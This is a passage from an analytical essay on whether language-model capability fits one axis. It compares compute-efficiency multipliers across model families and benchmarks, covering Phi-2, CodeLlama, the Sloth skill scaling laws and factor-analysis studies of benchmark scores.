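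Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at the 2023 level of compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and the change in how developers split compute, both of which help more at larger scales. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress with data and model size held fixed was about 1.6-fold per year.

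The large-scale figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the figure assumes that the lines continue for almost five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. A better-tuned LSTM could also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have put far more effort into scaling Transformers.

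The result seems to conflict with the historical study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They allowed for both a constant multiplier and changes in the exponents in one equation, and concluded that nearly all progress came from the multiplier and that changes in the exponents were negligible. But in historical data the newest models are usually also the largest, so an advantage that grows with compute looks much like one that grows with time. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

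In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress favored large scales but suggest that this may not be a fixed property of algorithms. Developers were increasing compute throughout the period, so they had reason to look for methods that work well with a lot of it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found other methods.

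Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, which is one of the main differences between current families. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a case in which the better choice of data depends on the amount of compute. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, removing low-quality text helps when compute is small, but with enough compute it is better to keep everything. A family trained on heavily filtered data could therefore lead at small sizes and fall behind at large ones.

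Forethought also questions the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier work. It cites two studies in which the gain over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. If the gain does grow with compute, a mixture-of-experts family such as DeepSeek-V3 should become more compute-efficient relative to families like Llama 2 as both scale up.

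### Predicting one family from another

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected training losses from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. Each law has five adjustable numbers: one for the loss that remains however large the model, two for the effect of parameters and two for the effect of training tokens. All five often differed dramatically between families, including the exponents that determine how quickly loss falls with scale.

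The families' curves are closer together than the differences in their exponents suggest. Families with a higher exponent also tend to have a larger coefficient, and the two partly cancel over the range of sizes that developers trained, so families with quite different exponents can still have similar losses in that range. Three principal components account for 99.5% of the variation in the five numbers.

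To test how well one family's curve predicts another's, Choshen and colleagues took the two numbers that describe the effect of parameter count from an earlier study and estimated only the remaining numbers from the new family. This often worked with a single model size. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, they predicted the loss of the 7B model to within 1% from a 1B training run. Predictions were less accurate when the target was much larger than the model they started from. For OPT-175B, the error was 15% from the 30B model, 25% from the 13B and 37% from the 8.7B. Assuming that the target would do no better than the best smaller model gave an average error of 18% across families.

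Choshen and colleagues regard a 4% error in predicted loss as about the best achievable, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. That is accurate enough for many decisions about how to train a model, but it is a loose test of compute efficiency because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a 4% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in compute, and a 15% difference to a factor of about 26. Even the 1% error for OLMo corresponds to a difference of about 22% in compute. One family can therefore predict another's loss quite well even if their compute multipliers drift by a factor of two or more as they scale.

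## Does a family's efficiency advantage hold for every capability?

A family's multiplier could be 10 for programming and 2 for common sense, even if neither value changes from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The adjusted single-axis claim rules this out, because it gives each family only one multiplier. The comparison of Qwen1.5 with DeepSeek-Coder suggested such differences, but it relied on fitted regression weights, and models' benchmark scores provide a more direct test.

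### The condition for several factors

With several factors, the earlier formula for M applies to each factor separately. If family f's line for factor k has slope θ_fk and starting level ν_fk, its multiplier relative to family g on that factor is M_k, where:

log M_k = [(θ_fk − θ_gk) log C + ν_fk − ν_gk] / θ_gk

A single multiplier m has to work for every factor and at every level of compute, so both families need the same list of slopes, θ. That leaves log M_k = (ν_fk − ν_gk)/θ_k, which is the same for all factors only if:

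ν_f − ν_g = θ × log m

A family's efficiency advantage is the same for every capability only if its lead on each factor is proportional to what extra compute would have added to that factor. Suppose ten times the compute adds 1.0 to a knowledge factor and 0.5 to a programming factor. A family that leads by 0.6 in knowledge and 0.3 in programming has a compute multiplier of about 4 on both. A family that leads by 0.3 on both has a multiplier of about 2 for knowledge and about 4 for programming, even though its two leads are equal.

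In an intermediate case, one family's slopes are all 20% higher than the other's, and its head start on each factor is proportional to its slope on that factor. The multiplier then changes with scale but is the same for every factor at any given scale. As compute grows, the two families follow the same path at different rates. Capability would still be one-dimensional, but multiplying compute by a constant would no longer give a model's position.

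When the condition fails, the multiplier depends on the task. We can split any head start into a part along θ and a remainder r, so that ν_f − ν_g = aθ + r. On a task with weights β, the multiplier is:

log m_task = a + (β · r)/(β · θ)

The denominator is how much the task's logit rises when compute increases tenfold. On a task that improves slowly with compute, even a small remainder produces a very large or very small multiplier.

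### Phi-2 and CodeLlama

Ruan and colleagues published enough data to calculate multipliers for individual benchmarks. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, used 2.27 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute of Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 70B used exactly ten times as much compute as Llama-2 7B, so the difference between their logits is the Llama-2 slope per tenfold increase in compute.

On MMLU, the two Llama-2 models have logits of −0.25 and 0.84, which gives a slope of 1.09 per tenfold increase in compute. Phi-2's score of 57.9% has a logit of 0.32, which is 0.57 above Llama-2 7B. Dividing 0.57 by 1.09 gives 0.52, so a Llama-2 model would need 10^0.52, or 3.3, times the compute of Llama-2 7B to match Phi-2. That is 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12 times what Phi-2 used. The table repeats the calculation for all seven benchmarks in the data. The scores come mostly from public leaderboards, so they differ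 slightly from the ones Meta reported.

| Benchmark | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Phi-2 | Llama-2 slope | Phi-2's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 29.9% | 49.4% | 1.07 | 222 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 44.9% | 44.2% | 0.24 | 29 |
| ARC-C | 53.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 0.60 | 13 |
| MMLU | 43.8% | 69.8% | 57.9% | 1.09 | 12 |
| Winogrande | 74.0% | 83.7% | 73.5% | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| HellaSwag | 77.7% | 87.3% | 74.9% | 0.68 | 2.2 |
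| XWinograd | 75.5% | 82.5% | 52.7% | 0.42 | 0.014 |

If the adjusted claim were true, the seven values in the last column would be equal, apart from noise. They range over a factor of about 15,000, but the two extreme values are unreliable.

The HumanEval multiplier depends on extrapolation because Phi-2 outscores even Llama-2 70B, so the Llama-2 line has to be extended to six times the compute of that family's largest model. HumanEval also has only 164 problems. The multiplier would be about 130 if Llama-2 70B's score were one standard error higher, and about 500 if it were one standard error lower. Some of the advantage could also be preparation for the test, if Phi-2's textbook-like training data resembled HumanEval's short exercises.

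XWinograd questions have two options, so Phi-2's 52.7% is barely better than guessing. The much smaller Pythia-160M scores 52.4%. Correcting for guessing lowers Phi-2's multiplier from 0.014 to about 0.00003, so the exact figure is unreliable. But Phi-2 clearly does much worse on XWinograd than expected for its compute, probably because the benchmark covers several languages and Phi-2's training data was mostly English.

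The comparison between MMLU and HellaSwag is more reliable. Both have thousands of questions, and Phi-2's scores are within or just below the range of the two Llama-2 models' scores. Correcting for guessing changes the multiplier only from 12 to 14 on MMLU and from 2.2 to 2.1 on HellaSwag. Phi-2's advantage is therefore about six times as large on academic knowledge as on everyday common sense.

Errors in the estimate of Phi-2's compute can't explain that ratio. If including the compute used to generate its synthetic training data raised the total tenfold, all seven multipliers would fall tenfold and their ratios wouldn't change. Comparisons across benchmarks are therefore more reliable than comparisons across developers, where errors in compute don't cancel.

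The same problem is visible in CodeLlama without any calculation. Each CodeLlama model is a Llama-2 model that Meta trained further, mainly on code, so it has had more training than its Llama-2 counterpart.

| | Llama-2 7B | CodeLlama 7B | Llama-2 70B | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1.06 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.27 × 10^24 |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 33.5% | 29.9% | 54.9% |
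| MMLU | 43.8% | 31.1% | 69.8% | 59.7% |
| HellaSwag | 77.7% | 60.8% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

The additional compute more than doubled the 7B model's programming score but lowered its MMLU score by 13 points. On the Llama-2 lines, CodeLlama 7B has a multiplier of 11 on HumanEval and 0.25 on MMLU. No single constant can place it correctly on both benchmarks, because one multiplier is above 1 and the other is below 1. The 70B model's scores changed in the same directions, so the pattern isn't an accident of one training run.

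Both examples are unusual. Meta deliberately specialised CodeLlama, and Phi-2 was already an outlier in compute efficiency. They show that the adjusted claim does not hold for every family, but it could still be approximately true of general-purpose ones.

### One efficiency number per skill

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, built a scaling law that gives each family a separate efficiency number for each skill. The name is a loose abbreviation of "skills scaling laws". For family i and skill k, with s for parameters and t for training tokens, the equation is:

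S_ik = ν_ik + p_k log s + q_k log t + w_k (log s)(log t)

A benchmark's score then depends on a weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-curve that can start at the level of random guessing:

score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(λ · S_i + b)

In Sloth, the slopes p, q and w differ between skills but not between families, and only the starting level, ν_ik, depends on the family. Sloth therefore assumes the first half of the several-factor condition, equal slopes across families, but not the second, so a family can be ten times as efficient in one skill and average in another. With only one skill, Sloth would match the adjusted claim, except that it gives parameters and tokens separate slopes.

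Sloth is considerably simpler than a version that takes only compute as input and has a separate starting level for every family on every benchmark. For 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 159 adjustable parameters and the other version has 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They held out one family at a time, except for its smallest model, and used the equations to predict the scores of its larger models. Forecasters are often in this position, with one small model trained and a larger one planned. Two of the baselines used compute as their only input. One was Owen's curve, which has no family differences, and the other added the family-specific starting levels.

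Sloth was often more accurate than both, and it matched or beat a version that treated every benchmark as a separate skill. A few numbers can therefore describe a family's strengths and weaknesses on 12 benchmarks. On some benchmarks, Sloth predicted almost as well without any family-specific numbers, so families differ little there after accounting for model size and tokens.

Sloth's main tests don't show whether one efficiency number per family would have been enough. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, comes closer to testing this. It uses 285 models in 170 families, counting base and fine-tuned versions as separate families. Its selection criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, improved sharply between one skill and three, then levelled off at around four. A single skill with one efficiency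 number per family therefore fits clearly worse, even after the penalty.

The follow-up also estimates the correlation between a family's efficiency in one skill and its efficiency in another. Under the adjusted claim, these correlations would all be 1, because a family's head start in each skill would be the same constant multiplied by that skill's slope. The estimates are positive, and several exceed 0.5, including those between mathematics and logical reasoning and between common sense and instruction following. Families that are efficient in one skill therefore tend to be efficient in others, but a correlation of 0.5 means one advantage accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

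Some of this imperfect correlation comes from fine-tuning rather than the original training. The posterior estimates for Yi-1.5 and Yi-1.5-chat, which share nearly all their training compute, differ clearly in instruction following but very little in other skills. Families also have fewer than two models on average, so errors in one model's scores can look like a trait of its family.

Both studies assume that slopes are equal across families, so neither tests it. The follow-up predicted the scores of larger models in several families from smaller ones, and nearly all the actual scores fell within its 95% prediction intervals. That is reassuring, but the intervals were wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. The follow-up proposes separate slopes for each family as future work.

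### Equal compute, different skills

Compute is 6 × s × t, where s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens, so its logarithm is log s + log t plus a constant. In Sloth's equation, total compute therefore determines a skill within a family only if parameters and tokens have equal slopes and the term combining them is zero. Otherwise, a developer can change a model's skills by trading parameters for training tokens at the same total compute.

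Maia Polo and colleagues found that the slopes differ between skills. Reasoning, measured mainly with mathematics, science and logic benchmarks, depended mostly on model size and only slightly on training tokens. Knowledge, covering school science and common sense, depended strongly on both. Instruction following also rose with both, but instruction tuning changed it far more. Because this tuning uses a tiny fraction of a model's compute, total compute is a particularly poor predictor of instruction following.

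The follow-up published its slopes with standard errors. It measures efficiency in standard deviations between families, which makes the size of the effect easy to judge. The last column applies the equations to two hypothetical models from one family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other with 70 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Each takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

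| Skill, with its defining benchmark | Slope on parameters | Slope on tokens | Lead of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (± 0.05) | 0.77 (± 0.09) | +0.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 (± 0.06) | 0.32 (± 0.09) | +1.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (± 0.06) | 0.38 (± 0.08) | −1.2 |
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.66 (± 0.11) | 0.45 (± 0.15) | −0.4 |

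On these estimates, the small model is better at mathematics by about as much as a fourfold increase in compute would provide, and worse at common sense by about as much as a tenfold increase would. These gaps are as large as typical differences between families, even though the two models share a recipe and a compute budget.

However, the two studies disagree about which skills depend more on model size and which depend more on training tokens. In Sloth, the skill defined partly by HellaSwag improves more with tokens, whereas in the follow-up, HellaSwag performance improves more with size. Mathematics is part of Sloth's reasoning skill, which depends more on size, but in the follow-up it depends more on tokens.

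Part of the disagreement comes from defining the skills differently. Another likely cause is that in many families, every model is trained on the same number of tokens. Sloth fits each family's starting level separately, so it can estimate the effect of tokens only from families whose models differ in token count. The follow-up treats family efficiencies as random draws from one distribution, so it also uses differences between families. Newer families usually have both more tokens and better data, so the follow-up may attribute to tokens gains in mathematics that came from better data.

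Controlled training runs avoid that confusion. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each level, they varied the split between parameters and tokens and measured loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions and coding tasks. For the same compute, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less data than the best model for coding tasks. The researchers developed this hypothesis on one group of datasets and confirmed it on another.

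Roberts and colleagues then checked whether the difference came from the training mixture, which was about 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code. At the lowest level of compute, they trained 16 models on each of several mixtures. Increasing the share of code increased the best model size for code, and increasing the share of knowledge-rich text did the same for knowledge. But when each skill had the same share of relevant data, knowledge still needed a larger model than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

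The mixtures also reproduce the CodeLlama result under controlled conditions. As the share of code rose, loss on a collection of code fell steadily, while loss on ordinary and educational web text rose. With enough extra code, the models did better on coding tasks than models trained on the standard mixture with the next level of compute. Adding code therefore acted like extra compute for coding but like less compute for predicting web text.

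The split of compute between model size and training data probably has a modest effect for most real models. Loss changes little near the best split, so a developer can miss the ideal size for one skill by 20% or 30% with little increase in loss. The curves also get flatter as compute grows. At the lowest level of compute, the best model size differed by more than 30% depending on the text used to measure loss. The gap was smaller at the three highest levels, though still above 10%. The split matters more when developers train small models on far more data than is ideal, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

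### Specialties in recent models

Models differ especially widely in compute efficiency on mathematics. Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression on 785 models using scores on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. After they accounted for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 186 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 11 on MATH Level 5 and 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, and developer effects were also somewhat larger on MATH Level 5.

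If each model had a single multiplier, the spread would be the same on both benchmarks, apart from noise. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. But noise could account for part of the difference, because weak models score close to zero on MATH Level 5, and near zero a one-point change moves the logit a lot. Some scores also came from tests with no worked examples, while most came from tests with four. A wider spread alone doesn't show that different models lead on the two benchmarks. Correlating each model's residuals on both would test that directly.

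Models from 2024 and 2025 show clearer signs of specialisation by developer. In the analysis that Greg Burnham published for Epoch AI, the second principal component, which he named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant. Its weights nevertheless form a recognisable pattern:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
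| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on this component are all Anthropic's, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest are all OpenAI's and include GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Burnham thinks the pattern matches Anthropic's focus on agents and coding, and takes it as slight evidence that general capability comes from developers working on many abilities at once.

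He filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which may have exaggerated the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model may often be other Claude models, so this method would make the group look more uniform than it is.

Ho and colleagues analyzed much the same data without this step, comparing each model's actual scores with those predicted by the single-number equation behind the ECI. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

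These opposite errors matter more than a poor fit on one benchmark. Raising Claude's capability value would correct its SWE-bench prediction but worsen its GeoBench error, and raising Gemini's would do the opposite. A compute multiplier can't correct both errors either, because it only moves a model up or down the same scale. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation, because they singled out the two benchmarks for fitting badly.

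Later data support part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general ECI with separate indices for the two fields. In most generations, including the models available in May 2026, Claude's software engineering index was higher than its general ECI. Its mathematics index was lower, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap was within one point.

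A rough conversion to compute shows how large that gap is. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public scale and 0.68 or 0.84 above it on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, depending on the Sonnet release. One point is therefore about 0.04 on the original scale. At the average slope of the three Llama generations, a one-point gain corresponds to roughly 25% more compute, and a five-point gain to roughly three times the compute. The Llama slope may not apply to Claude, but a one-point gap is small on any plausible slope.

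### How much the departures matter

These specialties are small compared with the differences in general capability. PC-1 captured nearly 80% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data, and Epoch AI found that correlations were only moderately weaker across fields than within them. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between a benchmark and the ECI, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is also an input to the index.

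Small differences between predicted and actual scores can correspond to large differences in compute, because scores rise slowly as compute grows. In the earlier example, a factor that captured 80% of a benchmark's variance left a typical error of about 9 points. Near a score of 50%, 9 points is 0.36 on the logit scale, which corresponds to nearly three times the compute at the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79. A single capability number can therefore describe models well overall even if the compute multiplier for a particular task is routinely off by a factor of about three.

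That matters less the further apart the models are in training compute. Compute in the data of Ruan and colleagues varies by a factor of nearly 50,000, so a threefold error almost never reverses the order of a model near the bottom of that range and one near the top. When two models' compute differs by only a factor of two or three, specialisation can easily determine which is better at a given task. Phi-2 used about a quarter of the compute of Llama-2 7B, yet it scores higher on HumanEval, MMLU, ARC-C and TruthfulQA and lower on the other three benchmarks.

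## Is the first factor one ability or many that rise together?

A large first factor could come from one general ability inside AI models, which compute increases and every task draws on, or from separate abilities that usually improve together. A single capability axis would be easiest to trust if there were one general ability. The difference matters for forecasts because separate abilities could stop rising together if developers changed what they work on.

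### Two explanations for the same correlations

Greg Burnham described both possibilities in the Epoch AI analysis that found the "Claudiness" component. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In his "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do this work for every ability because customers want all of them.

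AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next token in fairly uncurated web text, yet they overtook specialized programs at many language tasks.

Simple equations show why benchmark scores look alike in the two worlds. Let G be a model's general ability, R the total resources behind it (compute, staff, methods and data) and a_i the weight of either one on benchmark i:

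- **Deep:** score_i = a_i × G + noise_i
- **Contingent:** score_i = a_i × R + s_i + noise_i

Here s_i is how well the developer happened to do on the ability that benchmark i tests. In both worlds, the covariance between benchmarks i and j is a_i × a_j times the variance of G or R. Factor analysis combines s_i and the noise into the unique part of each score, so the two equations have the same form.

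Suppose ten abilities each have their own benchmark. The shared term R has a standard deviation of 2, each ability-specific term s_i has a standard deviation of 1, every weight is 1, and there is no noise. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first principal component captures (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82% of the variance. That is about as large as the first component in real benchmark data, even though the example has no general ability.

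Psychologists have had the same dispute about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests correlate and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of scores on a set of tests, from psychological g, a capacity that causes people to do well on all of them. The first component typically captures 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Several theories explain this component without psychological g. In mutualism, separate abilities help each other grow. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on many small skills, and scores correlate because the tests share some of those skills.

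Thomson's theory can also explain why benchmark scores correlate. If there are 1,000 unrelated small skills and each benchmark score is the sum of 800 chosen at random, two benchmarks share about 640 skills and correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8. This correlation doesn't require developers to coordinate anything.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing in training and seeing which scores change. Earlier examples already count against the extreme versions of both. CodeLlama improved at programming but scored lower on MMLU, which couldn't happen if a single ability determined every score. But from Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 70B, scores rose on all seven benchmarks in the earlier comparison, although Meta trained both models on the same number of tokens with much the same recipe, so it didn't need a separate project for each skill. The training data already covered those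 skills, however, so compute may have improved many separate abilities at once.

Burnham finds stronger evidence for the contingent world in developers' heavy spending on specialized data, such as reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. Developers would have less need for such data if every skill improved together. This evidence isn't decisive, because training in those environments might generalize well. He suggests testing models on an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

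### Does the first factor stand in for model size?

Another approach is to remove a known common cause and see how much correlation remains. Ryan Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size. He tested this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm.

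The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11. Kearns then fitted an S-curve to each subtask's scores against the logarithm of parameter count, and correlated the residuals, which are the differences between the actual scores and the curve. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

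Most of the correlation therefore remains among models of the same size, but it could arise in either world. In the deep world, models of the same size can differ in general ability because their developers used different data and methods. In the contingent world, a developer with better data and methods is likely to improve many skills at once. Models with the same parameter count can also be trained on different numbers of tokens, so differences in compute may explain part of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

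Kearns next compared several statistical models, each with five factors. The simplest treats scores as weighted sums of the factors plus error. His own "structured capabilities" model changes this by converting scores to logits, with a correction for guessing, and using parameter count to predict the factors. The table also includes a version of his model without parameter count.

| Statistical model | Logits | Parameter count | Shares of the variance that subtasks have in common |
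|---|---|---|---|
| Linear factor model | No | No | 72%, 16%, smaller factors |
| Logit factor model | Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14%, smaller factors |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14%, smaller factors |

The table doesn't support Kearns's explanation that the 72% factor stands in for size. Converting the scores to logits is enough to break up the factor, and adding parameter count then changes the split by only one percentage point. The factors in the structured model also still correlate with size. Parameter count explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three largest factors, compared with 47% for the dominant factor in the linear model. Adding parameter count to the logit version improved two of six measures of fit and worsened the other four.

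The logit conversion may matter so much because it gives models near the guessing level a large influence, as it can on MMLU-Pro. On two-option questions, a rise in accuracy from 51% to 55% counts as much as one from 60% to 79%. Eight of the 19 subtasks have two options, and most of those have 250 questions or fewer, so a four-point difference is little more than one standard error.

The more even split does not show that the abilities are separate either. Kearns's equations allow the factors to correlate, so each factor may capture part of one broad dimension, as can happen after rotation.

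He also compared how well the methods predict an unseen subtask. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the remaining subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error on the logit scale was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone.

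The difference between the first two methods could easily be chance (p = 0.637). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but one subtask, on working out when events happened, accounts for about 70% of its average advantage. Without that subtask, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. A paired comparison, which is more sensitive because it matches errors by subtask, gives a p-value of about 0.18. The much larger gap between both methods and parameter count is more informative because it shows that models of the same size differ in ways that carry over from one subtask to another. This fits the earlier finding that benchmark scores usually predict new tasks better than compute does.

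### Treating the base model as a common cause

A fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities from its base model. If one base is better than another at both reasoning and mathematics, its fine-tuned versions will tend to be better at both, so the two skills will correlate across a leaderboard even if neither affects the other. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) removed this effect in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* by comparing models that share a base. They identified the bases of 3,360 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores each model on six benchmarks.

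Jin and colleagues first ran PCA separately on the versions of each of eight popular base models. For five of them, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the top three components covered almost the same space, so fine-tuning changed scores in much the same few directions. The components for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were clearly different. Components from a table that pools base models may therefore describe a particular family poorly. When they hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B versions and estimated them from the rest, they got smaller errors using only other Qwen2.5-14B versions than using the whole leaderboard.

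They then looked for a causal order among three capabilities:

1. For each base model, find three statistically independent sources of variation in its versions' scores.
2. Find one set of weights, shared by all the bases, that converts benchmark scores into capabilities. Each capability may depend only on its own source and on capabilities earlier in the order.
3. Try every order and keep the one that leaves the least dependence between the sources.

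For four base models, this gave a chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. The three capabilities closely track BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval (a test of obeying explicit instructions) and MATH Level 5. On the published weights, general problem-solving accounts for only 14% to 38% of the variation in instruction following among versions of the same base model.

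Testing a causal claim requires an intervention, so Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on about 500 examples of IFEval-style instructions. The table gives the models' scores in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 | 44 → 44 |
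| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 | 53 → 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 | 41 → 40 |

Instruction-following scores on IFEval rose by 17 to 47 points while the other scores barely moved. This is hard to explain if a single ability determines every score. However, base models may do badly on IFEval partly because they haven't been trained to follow instructions, rather than because they lack the ability.

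The evidence that instruction following improves mathematics is weaker. Both Qwen models gained a few points on MATH Level 5, but Llama-3-8B gained nothing even though its IFEval score quadrupled. Jin and colleagues suggest that part of such a gain may come from formatting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning.

General problem-solving is the capability most closely tied to compute. BIG-Bench Hard scores roughly follow an S-curve in the base model's training compute, which explains 57% of their variation. Fine-tuning shifts that curve by less than two points. This suggests that the original training run largely determines general problem-solving, while fine-tuning that uses little compute can greatly change a narrower skill.

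The general capability is also the least stable part of the result. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, this capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the other two kept their meanings. They had also left out Qwen2-7B, which fitted the shared chain less well. More fundamentally, comparing versions of the same base model removes nearly all the differences due to pretraining. The method can therefore show how fine-tuning changes separate skills, but it can't show whether more pretraining compute raises one ability or many.

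### Factors depend on the sample

Factor analysis explains differences between the models in a sample, so changing the sample can change the factors. The ADeLe Team, which published a rival way of measuring capabilities in *Nature* in 2026, points out that an ability shared by every model produces no factor. Nearly all current language models can write grammatical English, for example, so grammar hardly contributes to the differences between them, however much their other abilities depend on it. An ability that every model lacks produces no factor either. A factor can therefore appear when some models acquire an ability and disappear once all of them have it.

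AI research lacks the fairly stable population that human psychology studies, and it hasn't had decades of work on making its tests diverse. Krakauer adds that models are not independent draws from a population, since each developer builds on earlier models, trains on much the same web text as its competitors and works to raise scores on known benchmarks. All of this can make scores correlate without a shared mechanism.

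Krakauer examined whether the first factor changes over time, using four benchmarks. It captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. We would expect a decline if developers had begun to specialize. But four models are far too few to establish a decline, as Krakauer acknowledges, and the first component still explained 79% of the variance across Zhu's 96 configurations of recent models.

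The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* reports that factor models of the first Open LLM Leaderboard often failed to converge during attempts to improve their fit, while the second version, which used different benchmarks, had an interpretable structure. *AI Cartography* (2026) finds substantial systematic error, unrelated to the abilities being measured, under every factor structure it tests. If such error affects several benchmarks in the same way, it can look like a shared ability.

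Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines swapping the populations, so that AI models take IQ tests and people take AI benchmarks. He expects the general factor would be much weaker in both cases. He thinks one axis works fairly well for people because human brains resemble each other, and another works fairly well for language models because they also resemble each other, but the two axes may point in different directions.

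A factor can be stable across models without corresponding to a part or process inside any one of them. Across several decades of computers, for example, processor speed, memory and disk space all rise together, so PCA would find a dominant "general computer factor". But no component of a computer corresponds to this factor, and adding memory doesn't speed up the processor. Maimon and colleagues accordingly describe their analogy between language models and human test-takers as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

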